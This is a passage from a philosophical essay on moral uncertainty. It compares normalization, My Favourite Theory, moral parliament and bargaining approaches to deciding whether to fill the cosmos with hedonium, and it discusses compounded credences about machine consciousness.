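These arguments are weaker than they may sound. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that other reasonable assumptions about distance lead to range normalization, or to a rule based on distance from the median option. Other assumptions about voting power lead to a rule based on the average gap between pairs of options. Only variance normalization follows from both approaches, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues endorse it tentatively. A collaborator is less hopeful, writing in the blog post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the search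 for a principled rule has failed "in a certain sense".

### The running example with equal say

The choice between the two rules hardly matters for hedonium. Under hedonism, the three options have an average value of 3,337 and a standard deviation of about 4,711. The table gives all the rescaled values.

| | Ordinary contented lives | Varied flourishing civilization | Hedonium | Gap between civilization and hedonium |
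|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Range** | | | | |
| Hedonism | 0 | 0.0009 | 1 | 0.9991 |
| Linear pluralist view | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bounded rival | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Variance** | | | | |
| Hedonism | −0.708 | −0.706 | 1.414 | 2.120 |
| Linear pluralist view | −0.707 | 1.414 | −0.707 | 2.121 |
| Bounded rival | −0.593 | 1.408 | −0.815 | 2.224 |

The stakes after rescaling, shown in the last column, are almost equal. With range normalization, the break-even credence in hedonism is 50.02% against either rival. With variance normalization, it is 50.01% against the linear pluralist view and 51.2% against the bounded rival. With a shared unit, the figures were 9.1% and 0.1%, respectively.

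Under range normalization, someone with 20% credence in hedonism and 80% in the linear pluralist view should therefore choose the civilization, which scores 0.80 against 0.20 for hedonium. At 10% credence in hedonism, the scores are 0.90 and 0.10. With a shared unit, she should make hedonium in both cases.

The value that hedonism assigns to hedonium also matters much less under range normalization. If it were a million instead of 10,000, the break-even credence would still be about 50%. If it were only 100, the break-even credence would be 52.4%, compared with 91.7% under a shared unit. So giving every theory an equal say helps hedonism when its stakes are relatively low.

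Giving every theory an equal say works like a vote in which each theory's share is your credence in it. Making hedonium could still win if enough pluralist theories favored it, and additive ones would, since they assign its pleasure as much value as hedonism does. Someone with 10% credence in hedonism and 45% in additive pluralism, a combined majority, should therefore make hedonium even under equal say.

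### Which options count

Suppose we add a fourth option, a planet of cheerful slaves, to the three we have normalized over so far. Its value is 5 on hedonism and −9,000 on the linear pluralist view. The civilization is better on both theories, so nobody should choose this planet. But adding it widens the linear pluralist view's range from 999 to 10,000, which shrinks the normalized gap between the civilization and hedonium on that view to a tenth of its former size. The break-even credence falls to 9.1% with range normalization and 9.6% with variance normalization. Someone with 20% credence in hedonism and 80% in the linear pluralist view should now switch from the civilization to hedonium because we added an option she would never take.

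One of Sepielli's objections to Lockhart is this dependence on the available alternatives. MacAskill and colleagues accept that their own method has the same feature, and they are unsure how much it matters. In elections, this kind of dependence encourages tactical voting, but they point out that theories are not agents and cannot misreport their rankings. That removes one worry about the slave planet, but it doesn't explain why the planet should be relevant. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, any normalization that respects unanimous rankings and doesn't let one theory dictate must have this dependence.

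Variance normalization also depends on how we count options. If hedonium comes in two colours and we count them separately, the break-even credence against the linear pluralist view rises from 50.0% to 53.6%. MacAskill and colleagues deal with this by giving each option a weight, or "measure", and dividing that weight when they split the option, so the two colours together count for no more than hedonium did before. Range normalization doesn't have this problem because repeating an option doesn't change the highest or lowest value.

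A more thorough solution is to fix each theory's scale once, over all the choices a person might face. Philosophers call this the broad version of a normalization rule, and the version that uses only the current choice the narrow one. MacAskill and Ord, who helped develop variance normalization, tentatively favour the narrow version in their book with Bykvist, partly because nobody could work out where an option falls among all conceivable options. In their article with Cotton-Barratt, however, they favour the broad version and reply that a standard for right choices doesn't have to be easy to apply.

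The article's first reason against narrow rules is that they can produce cyclic choices. Suppose someone divides her credence equally among three theories. One ranks A above B above C, another B above C above A, and the last C above A above B. In a choice between two options, every theory has the same normalized gap, so the option that two theories favour wins. Under a narrow rule, she should therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. The second reason is that some choices matter more on one theory than on another, and a narrow rule cannot take account of this. A small lie, for example, may be grave for a Kantian and trivial for a utilitarian.

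The broad version can favor hedonium again. Suppose someone expects to face a hundred choices, including the one about the solar system. On hedonism and the linear pluralist view, the other 99 are minor, with a variance of 1 each. On the bounded rival, all hundred are equally important. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would equalize the average variance across the choices. For hedonism, this reduces the standard deviation from 4,711 to 471, which increases the gap between the civilization and hedonium from 2.12 to 21.2. The linear pluralist's gap grows by the same factor, so the break-even credence against that view is still 50%. The bounded rival's gap remains at 2.22, so the break-even credence against it falls to 9.5%. If hedonism and the bounded rival have equal influence over a lifetime of choices, hedonism can therefore have much more than half the influence over what happens to the cosmos.

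### The size of the universe

Broad rules need a fixed set of possibilities, which could be the set of futures that humanity could bring about. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* objects to range rules that use this set. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the part of the universe people could affect was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On an unbounded view, this made the best feasible future vastly better. A rule that holds the range constant must then give any option of a known size less than a billionth of its previous weight, whereas almost nothing changes on a view with a low limit on value.

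Suppose someone believed the solar system in the running example was the only one within reach, then learned of a billion more. Hedonism's normalized gap for that one system would drop from about 1 to about a billionth, and her break-even credence against the bounded rival would rise from 50% to 99.9999999%. Forethought finds it absurd that discovering a bigger universe should make unbounded views irrelevant to decisions.

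Cotton-Barratt and colleagues can avoid this because they weight options by a person's "fundamental prior", meaning her credences before she has any evidence. No discovery in astronomy would change those weights. But Forethought points out that someone who knew nothing about cosmology would have to allow for universes with far more resources than ours, perhaps infinitely many. An unbounded view has most at stake in those universes, so equal say might leave it with very little influence in this one.

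Forethought still considers variance normalization more plausible than the range rules, and finds that it gives unbounded views *more* influence over very good outcomes. Its example has three utilitarian views: one with no limit on value, one with limits on both good and bad, and one with a limit only on the good. "Common-sense utopia" is a happy, free society of about a hundred billion people, which is small by cosmic standards.

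| | No limits | Limits on good and bad | Limit on good only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

If we give the four outcomes equal weight and normalize by variance, the step from extinction to the best future is worth 1.41 on the view with no limits and 1.27 on the view that limits both the good and the bad. On the view that limits only the good, the step is worth about 0.0002, because the worst future accounts for nearly all of the variance.

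The choice of rule can change which risks seem worth taking. Forethought compares a cautious plan with an ambitious one. The cautious plan has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of extinction and a 5% chance of a near-best future. The ambitious plan has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If we divide credence equally among the three views and treat the gap between extinction and the best future as the same on each, the ambitious plan is far worse than extinction. With variance normalization, the cautious plan is only slightly better than the ambitious one.

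Hedonism is unbounded, so the broad version of variance normalization should help it a little against rivals that limit both good and bad. It should help hedonism a lot against rivals that limit the good but not the badness of suffering, since almost all of their influence would go towards preventing terrible futures. It gives hedonism no such advantage over the linear pluralist view, which is also unbounded.

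### Singer and the Dude

Baker objects that equal say ignores real differences in stakes. Suppose someone has 50% credence in Peter Singer's demanding view about helping the poor and 50% in Dudeism, a half-serious religion inspired by *The Big Lebowski* that teaches people to take it easy. Singer's view favours giving her money to charity, and Dudeism favours spending it on bowling and cocktails. Under normalization, the gap between these options is the same size on both views, so they tie, and if her credence in Dudeism rose to 51%, she should go bowling. Baker thinks she should obviously give most of her resources to charity, because much more is at stake if Singer is right. Sepielli (2006) made the same complaint about Lockhart's principle earlier, in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*.

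MacAskill and colleagues agree that nobody can be unfair to a theory, and that if a choice has low stakes on some theory, we should represent it that way. But they defend equal say only for theories whose stakes can't be compared. If there is no fact about whether more is at stake on one theory than on the other, the rule ignores no real difference. This answers the objection in principle, but Baker's example is persuasive because readers feel that they can compare Singer with the Dude. If they are right, equal say does not apply to that pair. Whether it applies to hedonism and its rivals depends on whether those theories share a unit of value.

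Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also consider using normalization even when theories can be compared, to stop a few high-stakes theories from dominating decisions. They liken this to limiting the influence of a "utility monster", a person whose preferences are so strong that satisfying them would always outweigh satisfying everyone else's. Baker's objection is much harder to answer here, because the rule would deliberately discard differences in stakes that everyone accepts are real. The broad version would not help. It lets stakes vary from one choice to another, but on Dudeism nothing ever matters much, and the rule would scale Dudeism up until a typical choice mattered as much on it as on Singer's theory.

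Someone with 20% credence in hedonism can make the same complaint. She may think there is a one-in-five chance that building the civilization would throw away nearly all the value the solar system could have had, and wonder why that should count for no more than the pluralist's loss. But a linear pluralist also thinks the wrong choice would lose nearly all the value, so the complaint is weaker against linear pluralism than Singer's is against Dudeism.

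### Plans that every theory ranks lower

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that rules of this kind can lead someone through a series of choices that is worse on every theory she takes seriously. To adapt his example, suppose someone has 50% credence in hedonism and 50% in a pluralist view. She is about to read a new paper that will raise her credence in one of them to 60%, but she doesn't know which. She will then choose between a project and a compromise. The project will be worth 5 on the theory the paper supports and 1 on the other, while the compromise will be worth 4 on both. The argument doesn't require a common unit, because it never adds a hedonist value to a pluralist one.

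With only two options, range and variance normalization give the same result, and the theory with 60% credence wins. So she will choose the project over the compromise, whichever theory the paper supports. If hedonism is true, there is a 60% chance that the paper will support it, so this plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Taking the compromise in both cases would give her 4. The figures are the same if pluralism is true, by symmetry. She can therefore know before reading the paper that following the rule has a lower expected value than compromising under either theory.

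Gustafsson shows that the argument works without the odd assumption that the options depend on what the paper supports. Suppose that a coin toss, unconnected with the paper, determines whether the project is worth 7 on hedonism and 1 on pluralism or the reverse, and that the compromise is worth 6 on both. Under the rule, she chooses the project when it is worth 7 on the theory that the paper supported, and the compromise otherwise. That plan has an expected value of 5.3 on each theory, whereas always compromising has a value of 6.

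She could try to avoid this by settling on the compromise beforehand and sticking to it after reading the paper. Gustafsson objects that this would mean ignoring new moral evidence, and that what she should do now shouldn't depend on options she can no longer reach. She could also normalize over all possible options, but on an unbounded theory such as the total view, their variance may be undefined. The fundamental prior was meant to fix that, but Gustafsson doubts that the credences someone had before seeing any evidence should determine what she ought to do today. He also endorses Marcus Pivato's complaint that the only justification for the weights is that the theory doesn't work without them.

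These objections to the broad version are separate from the charge that it recommends inferior plans. Gustafsson shows that anyone who maximizes expected value at a fixed exchange rate between theories avoids such plans, even if the rate is arbitrary. The broad version sets a fixed rate where it is well defined, so it should avoid them too. A supporter of equal say could also adopt a rate of ten hedonist units to one pluralist unit, which would make the stakes equal in the running example and put the break-even credence at 50%. To avoid Gustafsson's argument, she would have to use that rate in every other choice, even where it gave one theory far more than an equal say.

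## The case for not adding up value across theories

A fixed exchange rate between theories keeps a person's plans consistent, but neither hedonism nor pluralism provides one, and an arbitrary rate could determine what happens to billions of galaxies. Some philosophers therefore refuse to add hedonist value to pluralist value, which means they need another way to choose.

### Following the most credible theory

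My Favourite Theory is the simplest alternative. Someone who follows it chooses an option that the theory she finds most credible permits, and ignores the other theories. Gustafsson observes that many people already live this way, thinking of themselves as Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians and trying to act accordingly. He defended the rule in a 2014 article with Olle Torpman, but has since changed his mind because of sequential cases like the one about the new paper.

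Critics often object that the rule ignores stakes. Suppose someone is 51% sure of a theory that values one option at 5 and another at 4, and 49% sure of a theory that values the first at 1 and the second at 4. The rule picks the first option, which seems to risk a loss of 3 for a gain of 1. Gustafsson replies that this comparison assumes an exchange rate between the theories. Without one, we can't say that 3 units on the second theory amount to more than 1 unit on the first. He and Torpman also argue that the rule is immune to "value pumps", series of individually acceptable swaps that leave a person worse off than before.

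Under My Favourite Theory, someone with 15% credence in hedonism and 85% in pluralism should build the civilization, however much pleasure hedonium would contain. But pluralists disagree about which goods matter and how to weigh them. If she divides her 85% equally among ten versions of pluralism, each gets 8.5%, and hedonism becomes the theory she has most credence in. She should then make hedonium, although she is 85% sure that this is a mistake. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord 2021) gives a parallel case in which someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism has to act as an egoist because her credence is split among ten versions of utilitarianism.

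Gustafsson and Torpman proposed counting two theories as versions of the same one only if you are certain that you will never face a choice on which they disagree. This doesn't help the pluralist, because different versions of pluralism would surely disagree about what to do with a galaxy. But it would also split hedonism into separate theories. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that two classical utilitarians could disagree about what pleasure is, which kinds of brain produce it most efficiently and which experiences are best. Each set of answers implies a different recipe for hedonium. The favourite would then tend to be whichever view left the fewest details open, even if it belonged to an improbable family of theories.

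Gustafsson thinks a bias against theories with arbitrary details may be justified, since arbitrariness is a defect in a theory. But this bias seems to count the defect twice, because someone who thinks arbitrary details make a theory less plausible should already have lowered her credence in it.

A related rule, My Favourite Option, is to choose the option most likely to be permissible. If all ten versions of pluralism favour the same civilization, it is 85% likely to be permissible and wins easily. But if each version favours a different civilization, none is more than 8.5% likely to be permissible, and hedonium wins again, provided that the hedonists agree on which form of it is best. The rule works better for choices with a few obvious options than for designing a galaxy.

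### Acting on the true theory

The externalists mentioned earlier, such as Weatherson, think the search for a better rule is misguided because moral uncertainty makes no difference to what anyone ought to do. Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*, defends a version of this view. ("MITE" is short for "maximize intertheoretic expectation", another name for maximizing expected choiceworthiness.)

Hedden accepts that, in one sense of "ought", what you ought to do depends on your uncertainty about facts. If your friend has a headache and you reasonably mistake rat poison for painkillers, you ought in this sense to hand over the pills. He gives three reasons to recognize this sense: you were in no position to know about the poison, you needed guidance you could use, and you don't deserve blame. He tentatively argues that none of these reasons applies to moral uncertainty.

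If basic moral truths are a priori, anyone can in principle discover them by thinking, unlike the contents of a pill bottle. Hedden sees nothing wrong with wanting to think harder about a moral question, but he agrees with Weatherson that hedging between theories is fetishistic. On blame, he cites Elizabeth Harman's example of protesters who yell at women outside abortion clinics. Assuming that abortion is permissible and the yelling is wrong, the protesters seem blameworthy even if they formed their beliefs responsibly. And if moral ignorance excuses people, so does a brutal upbringing, yet nobody thinks there is a special sense of "ought" that depends on how someone was raised.

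If Hedden is right, a person's credence in hedonism does not affect whether she ought to make hedonium. She ought to make it if and only if the true moral theory requires it.

His argument about access to moral truth looks weak, because anyone can also work out the thousandth digit of π by thinking, yet MacAskill and Ord's bet on it still makes sense. The charge of fetishism also fits this case badly, because a person who wonders whether pleasure is the only thing good for the minds she might create may be worried about those minds rather than her own moral record.

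### Delegates and bargains

Another way to hedge without a common unit is to imagine a negotiation between delegates who represent the theories. Newberry and Ord develop Bostrom's idea of a "moral parliament", in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. If the person has 10% credence in hedonism, it gets 10 delegates out of 100. The delegates can trade votes, propose new options and agree on compromises before they vote.

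Under ordinary majority voting, delegates for one theory would win every vote if they held a majority, so they would have no reason to compromise. Newberry and Ord prefer "proportional chances voting", in which an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning, so even a small minority has something to bargain with.

The parliament leaves open which deal the delegates would reach. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, take an answer from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. The method begins with a "disagreement point", which is what each party gets if the talks fail. If the disagreement point is worth d₁ on the first theory and d₂ on the second, and the credences are p₁ and p₂, the bargain is the option A with the highest value of

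(CW₁(A) − d₁)^p₁ × (CW₂(A) − d₂)^p₂

Only options that give each theory at least its disagreement value are eligible. Because the formula multiplies the theories' gains, changing one theory's unit multiplies every option's score by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. Moving a theory's zero point has no effect, because subtracting the disagreement value cancels the shift. Splitting credence among identical copies of a theory has no effect either, because the copies' exponents add up to the original exponent. This avoids much of the problem My Favourite Theory has with how theories are counted.

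*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant 2025) shows how a bargain can be better than a simple split. Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism and in anti-natalism, the view that creating people is wrong. She can donate to a charity that helps people have children, one that provides contraception, or one that supplies bed nets against malaria. If f, c and m are the fractions of her money that go to each, the donation is worth 10f − 10c + 3m on the first theory and −10f + 10c + 3m on the second. If she gave half her money to each theory's preferred charity, the two halves would cancel out and the donation would be worth 0 on both theories. If she gives everything to bed nets, the donation is worth 3 on both, which gives the highest possible product of the two values. Jane should therefore fund bed nets, although neither theory ranks them first.

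When people negotiate, there is usually a fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Theories don't really negotiate, so someone has to choose this outcome, called the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates, including the worst outcome for each theory, doing nothing, and a lottery in which each theory's chance of determining the whole decision equals the decision-maker's credence in it.

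The lottery disadvantages risk-averse theories. In a 2022 report for the Happier Lives Institute, Harry Lloyd imagines a donor with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. If the value of health spending rises with the square root of the amount spent, while each dollar spent on future generations adds the same value, the bargain gives health only about half the money. Health gets less than 60% because, on the theory that favours it, a smaller guaranteed share is better than risking getting nothing.

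Lloyd's alternative, which he develops further with Kaczmarek and Plant, treats each theory as owning a share of a person's resources equal to her credence in it. If the theories make no deal, she spends each share as its theory recommends. They think many people find such a split natural, and note that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy follows a similar policy called "worldview diversification".

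### Dividing the cosmos

In the running example, suppose there are now 1,000 blocks of resources and someone has 10% credence in hedonism and 90% in the linear pluralist view. A fraction h of the blocks becomes hedonium, and the rest become civilizations. If we take all civilizations as the worst outcome for hedonism and all hedonium as the worst for pluralism, the average gain per block is 9,990h on hedonism and 999(1 − h) on pluralism. The product (9,990h)^0.1 × (999(1 − h))^0.9 is highest at h = 0.1, so 100 blocks become hedonium and 900 become civilizations.

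Treating the theories as owners gives the same division, because neither can gain from a trade if these are the only two uses for a block. If the disagreement point is to leave the matter lifeless, with a value of 0 on both theories, hedonium's share is 9.9%. The choice of rule matters much more than the choice of disagreement point here:

| Rule | Result at 10% credence in hedonism |
|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness with a shared unit | All hedonium |
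| Range or variance normalization | All civilizations |
| My Favourite Theory, counting pluralism as one theory | All civilizations |
| My Favourite Theory, counting pluralism as ten equally credible theories | All hedonium |
| Moral parliament, if the delegates make no deal | 10% chance of all hedonium |
| Bargaining | One-tenth hedonium |

Supporters of bargaining can also leave out the planet of cheerful slaves, which distorted the normalized results. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt recommend excluding such options when choosing the disagreement point. They add that supporters of normalization could exclude them too when measuring the spread of each theory's values, so this isn't a clear advantage for bargaining.

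### Trading galaxies

The result is very different if the other 90% of credence goes to the bounded rival. Suppose, as before, that the rival's limit is 10 for the whole cosmos and that a single civilization reaches it. The lottery, which serves as the disagreement point, has a 10% chance of producing no civilization, so its expected value on the rival theory is 9. A deal that reserves one block for a civilization and turns the other 999 into hedonium raises this to 10. On hedonism, the deal achieves about 99.9% of the possible value, compared with about 10% from the lottery.

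Expected choiceworthiness with a shared unit would convert even that one block into hedonium, since the expected gain is 999 and the expected loss is 9. The bargain resembles Bostrom's wish to keep the Milky Way and give up the other galaxies. Häggström found that wish hard to reconcile with taking hedonism seriously, but it makes sense as a compromise between hedonism and a view that values only a limited amount of civilization.

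If each theory owns a share of the blocks, the bounded rival starts with 900 and needs only one. On that theory, keeping, selling or giving away the other 899 would be equally good. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which George has most of his credence in a common-sense morality that permits him either to buy his dream car or to donate the money. They conclude that either use of that theory's share is appropriate. By the same reasoning, anything from 100 to 999 blocks of hedonium would be acceptable.

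Forethought describes how real groups with different moral views could make such trades. People with common-sense values might turn the Milky Way into their utopia while total utilitarians took every other accessible galaxy, giving each group a future close to the best possible by its own standards. Groups might also differ in how much they care about location, getting resources soon, or avoiding risk. For example, if hedonists owned star systems near Earth, they could swap them for a larger number of distant ones.

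Two linear views have less to gain from trade, because on each view every additional galaxy adds as much value as the last. Forethought suggests that they might still gain from "hybrid" goods, such as a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. Suppose a block devoted to such a society achieved 70% of the best possible gain on both hedonism and the linear pluralist view. Starting from a 10–90 division, Nash's method with equal exponents (since ownership already reflects the credences) devotes about 24% of the blocks to the hybrid society, the rest to the original civilization, and none to pure hedonium. Hedonism ends up with about 17% of its maximum gain instead of 10%, and pluralism with about 93% instead of 90%.

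A hybrid helps only if the percentages it achieves on the two theories add up to more than 100. Forethought doubts that such hybrids will often exist for linear views, because each view's best use of resources is probably very specific. Much of hedonium's supposed efficiency, for example, comes from leaving out memory, perception and language, which a wise being would need. Even two hedonists might have little to trade if they disagree about how to make hedonium.

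Trade also creates opportunities for extortion. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so she threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources. Someone indifferent to pain could similarly threaten hedonists by promising to make dolorium. If dolorium is as efficient as hedonium, as Shulman expected, 100 blocks of it would cancel all the value of the hedonists' 100 blocks. On views that weigh suffering more heavily than pleasure, fewer blocks would be enough. If the hedonists always gave in, nobody would make dolorium, but the hedonists could still lose most of their galaxies.

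Forethought considers threats an important problem but says little has been published on them, partly because drawing attention to threats may encourage them. The danger arises mainly between people. The ownership model rules out threats within one person's deliberation, because it assumes that without a deal, each theory's share goes to what that theory ranks highest.

### How bargains respond to stakes

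With 10% credence in hedonism and 90% in the linear pluralist view, bargaining assigns a tenth of the cosmos to hedonium whether its value under hedonism is 10,000 per block or a million. Kaczmarek and colleagues welcome this as protection against fanaticism. But the share would still be a tenth if that value were 11, barely above the civilization's 10. A hedonist who hardly cared which of the two filled the cosmos would have the same claim to resources as one who thought nearly all possible value was at stake.

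The appeal of dividing resources may also have little to do with bargaining. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that when both theories value resources linearly, Nash's formula ranks splitting a charity budget equally with tossing a suitably weighted coin for the whole budget. They doubt that most people who want to split would be just as happy with the coin toss. When the resource is the cosmos, the equivalent coin toss gives a 10% chance that everything becomes hedonium.

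When resources can't be divided, a lottery may be the only bargain available. Kaczmarek and two colleagues consider someone with 10% credence that she should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others. Under their model, she has a 10% chance of pushing him. One of the three finds that plausible, but another finds it wildly unattractive. They therefore offer a second version of their theory, in which she takes the option the lottery is most likely to select, so she doesn't push him.

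Under the second version, the result depends on how we divide up decisions. If someone decides the fate of 1,000 solar systems one at a time, and each must become either all hedonium or all civilization, hedonism at 10% credence loses every time. If she chooses a single plan for all of them, hedonism gets 100. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds, and think that any scale short of a plan for everything will be arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a person's options are the plans she can decide on at the time. That supports giving hedonism the 100 systems if someone can decide the whole allocation at once, but perhaps not if settlers reach the systems separately over millions of years.

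Bargaining theorists can still reject the charge that their method ignores stakes altogether. It is sensitive to how much is at stake *within* each theory, and this matters most in "Jackson cases", named after the philosopher Frank Jackson, where the sensible choice is one that the person knows is not the best. Lloyd gives a moral example:

| | First theory (credence 51%) | Second theory (credence 49%) |
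|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | −10 |
| Option B | 9 | 9 |
| Option C | −10 | 10 |

My Favourite Theory picks A, even though there is a 49% chance that A is terrible. If the two theories share a unit, B has an expected choiceworthiness of 9, while A's is only 0.2. Bargaining also selects B, and it doesn't need a shared unit. If bargaining failed and a lottery decided between A and C, the expected value would be 0.2 on the first theory and −0.2 on the second, so B is far better than the lottery on both theories.

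The same thing happens when different decisions matter most on different theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory, on which the donation matters most, and a common-sense theory, on which the killing matters most. If she applies bargaining to each choice separately, she should toss a coin both times. If she applies it to both choices together, she should let the two die and give the money to reducing extinction risk, which scores 9 out of a possible 10 on both theories.

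This reply works only when a good compromise exists. With only two indivisible options, Nash's method leads to a lottery under the most natural disagreement points, no matter how much more is at stake on one theory than on the other. In their 2019 paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness. In the revised version, published in 2024, they concluded that it was neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

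## The case that too many assumptions must hold at once

If a bargain gave hedonism a tenth of the cosmos, that tenth might still contain no pleasure, because the machines filling it might not feel anything. The figure of 10,000 used so far depends on hedonium working as intended. But hedonium is valuable only if several uncertain claims are all true, and claims that are each fairly likely can be very unlikely to all be true.

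### Three conditions

Hedonism has to be true, and h is the person's credence that it is. The theory of consciousness and pleasure behind the design also has to be true, and t is her credence in that theory given hedonism. Finally, the machines that engineers build have to meet the theory's conditions, and s is her credence that they will, given both hedonism and the theory. Her compounded credence that all three assumptions hold is h × t × s.

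This follows from the chain rule of probability:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The rule is exact, but it needs conditional probabilities. Suppose the theory has a 30% chance of being true. Engineers will meet its conditions with probability 0.5 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false, since a false theory would give them misleading test results. Their overall chance of meeting the conditions is then 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22. Multiplying 0.3 by 0.22 gives 6.6%, less than half the correct figure of 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%, because it double-counts the risk that the theory is false.

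In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, Chalmers (2023) multiplies credences correctly. He suggests a credence of over 50% that within a decade developers will build sophisticated AI systems with the features that leading theories of consciousness require, and a credence of at least 50% that such systems would be conscious if built. The product is 25% or more.

### The running example with doubts about the design

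Take h = 0.2, t = 0.3 and s = 0.5. These numbers are only illustrative, and the evidence for t and s is a separate matter. The compounded credence is 3%. If the other 80% of her credence goes to the linear pluralist view, and hedonium that feels nothing is worth 0, there are three cases:

| Case | Probability | Hedonium's advantage over the civilization |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism is true and hedonium works | 3% | 9,990 |
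| Hedonism is true and hedonium feels nothing | 17% | −10 |
| The linear pluralist view is true | 80% | −999 |

Hedonium's expected advantage is 299.7 − 1.7 − 799.2, or about −500, so she should build the civilization. If she were sure that hedonium would work, its expected advantage would be about 1,200 with the same 20% credence in hedonism. If she instead gives her other 80% credence to the bounded rival, the last row becomes −10 and hedonium's expected advantage is about 290.

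The general formula for the expected advantage is

h(t × s × 10,000 − 10) − (1 − h) × (rival stakes)

If h is 0.2, hedonium breaks even against the linear pluralist view when t × s is about 40%, and against the bounded rival when it is 0.5%. Doubts about the design can therefore easily be enough to reject hedonium in the first case, but in the second she would have to be almost certain that the design would fail. If t × s were below 0.1%, even a convinced hedonist should build the civilization, as long as its inhabitants were sure to be conscious.

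For someone who divides her credence among all three theories, hedonium now wins only if her credence in hedonism is more than about two-thirds of her credence in the linear pluralist view, up from a tenth. But a hedonist can offset the doubts by arguing for a figure higher than 10,000. A 15% chance of 10,000 is worth 1,500, which isn't enough against the linear pluralist view, but the same chance of 100,000 is worth 15,000, which is more than enough.

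### Whether the conditions are independent

Some reasons for believing hedonism are also reasons for doubting the theories of consciousness that would make hedonium easiest to build, so the general credibility of such a theory is not a reliable estimate of t.

One of those theories is illusionism, which holds that pains and pleasures are real but lack the special properties many philosophers attribute to them, such as being private and beyond physical description. On this view, being in pain is just being in a certain physical state. *Illusionists should try to build hedonium* argues that if illusionism is right, making hedonium is a difficult but ordinary scientific project. If it is wrong, engineers may only be able to assemble things that usually accompany consciousness in brains and hope that consciousness results, which the essay calls "cargo cult hedonium". The essay puts the probability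 of illusionism at about 60%.

In a leading argument for hedonism, Sinhababu's *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* claims that introspection is reliable about what our experiences are like and shows that pleasure is good. Our other moral beliefs come from processes that seem unreliable, because cultures have disagreed even about genocide and evolution selected for survival rather than moral truth. So pleasure is probably the only good thing. Someone who accepts hedonism for this reason trusts introspection a great deal, whereas illusionists think it misleads us about the nature of experience. If she supposes that hedonism is true, she should probably become less confident in illusionism. If her credence in it would fall from 60% to 30%, using 60% would double t and exaggerate hedonium's prospects.

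Kammerer (2022), in *Ethics Without Sentience*, argues more broadly that if materialism about the mind is true, conscious experience probably has no special moral significance. Dung, in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, replies that physicalism gives us no reason to think introspection is unreliable about whether experience matters morally. If Dung is right, supposing that hedonism is true should make less difference to t. Even so, *Illusionists should try to build hedonium* accepts that illusionists still have to explain, in purely physical terms, what makes pleasure good.

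Dependence can also make success more likely than a simple product suggests. Chalmers, for example, gives a one-in-three chance to each of six proposed requirements for consciousness, including feedback loops and a "global workspace" that shares information among the parts of a system. If the six were independent, a system that lacked all of them would have about an 8.8% chance of being conscious, or (2/3)⁶. He thinks they are not independent, which raises the figure somewhat. If either all six were real requirements or none were, the chance would be 67%. If they overlapped as little as possible, it would be zero. The six estimates allow any answer in that range, so judging how likely stripped-down machines are to feel anything also requires a view about how the requirements are related.

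### More than one way to succeed

The product t × s also leaves out lucky success. The designers' theory could be false and hedonium could still feel wonderful, if it happened to meet the true theory's conditions.

Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, allow for this when they assess whether AI systems and animals are conscious. They use 13 "stances", which range from scientific theories to informal views, such as that a system is conscious if it seems like a person when you interact with it. They estimate the probability that a system is conscious under each stance, then average the results, giving more weight to the stances that a small group of experts found more plausible. Several stances can therefore each contribute to the overall probability that a system is conscious.

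Applied to hedonium, the method might give these results, with made-up numbers:

| Theory | Credence, given hedonism | Chance that hedonium feels pleasure, given the theory | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers' theory | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Second theory | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| Third theory | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| All others | 25% | 0% | 0% |

The total is 31%, about double the original 15% but still short of the 40% that hedonium needs against the linear pluralist view. Even 31% may be too high, because the designers optimized the machines for the first theory. If one of the other theories is true, the machines might feel only mild pleasure. Suppose hedonium would then be worth 1,000 instead of 10,000. Its expected value on hedonism would be 1,660, only 160 more than the 1,500 from the designers' theory alone.

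The *moral* condition can also hold under additive pluralism, since additive pluralists value hedonium's pleasure as much as hedonists do. But they value the civilization at about 1,000, so they favour hedonium only if its chance of working is above about 10%. At 15%, hedonium's advantage on their view is only 500. For someone with 20% credence in hedonism, 20% in additive pluralism and 60% in the linear pluralist view, the civilization still has the higher expected choiceworthiness, by about 200. Doubts about the design therefore weaken the case for hedonium much more under additive pluralism, the view that helps it most besides hedonism, than under hedonism itself.

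### How many steps to count

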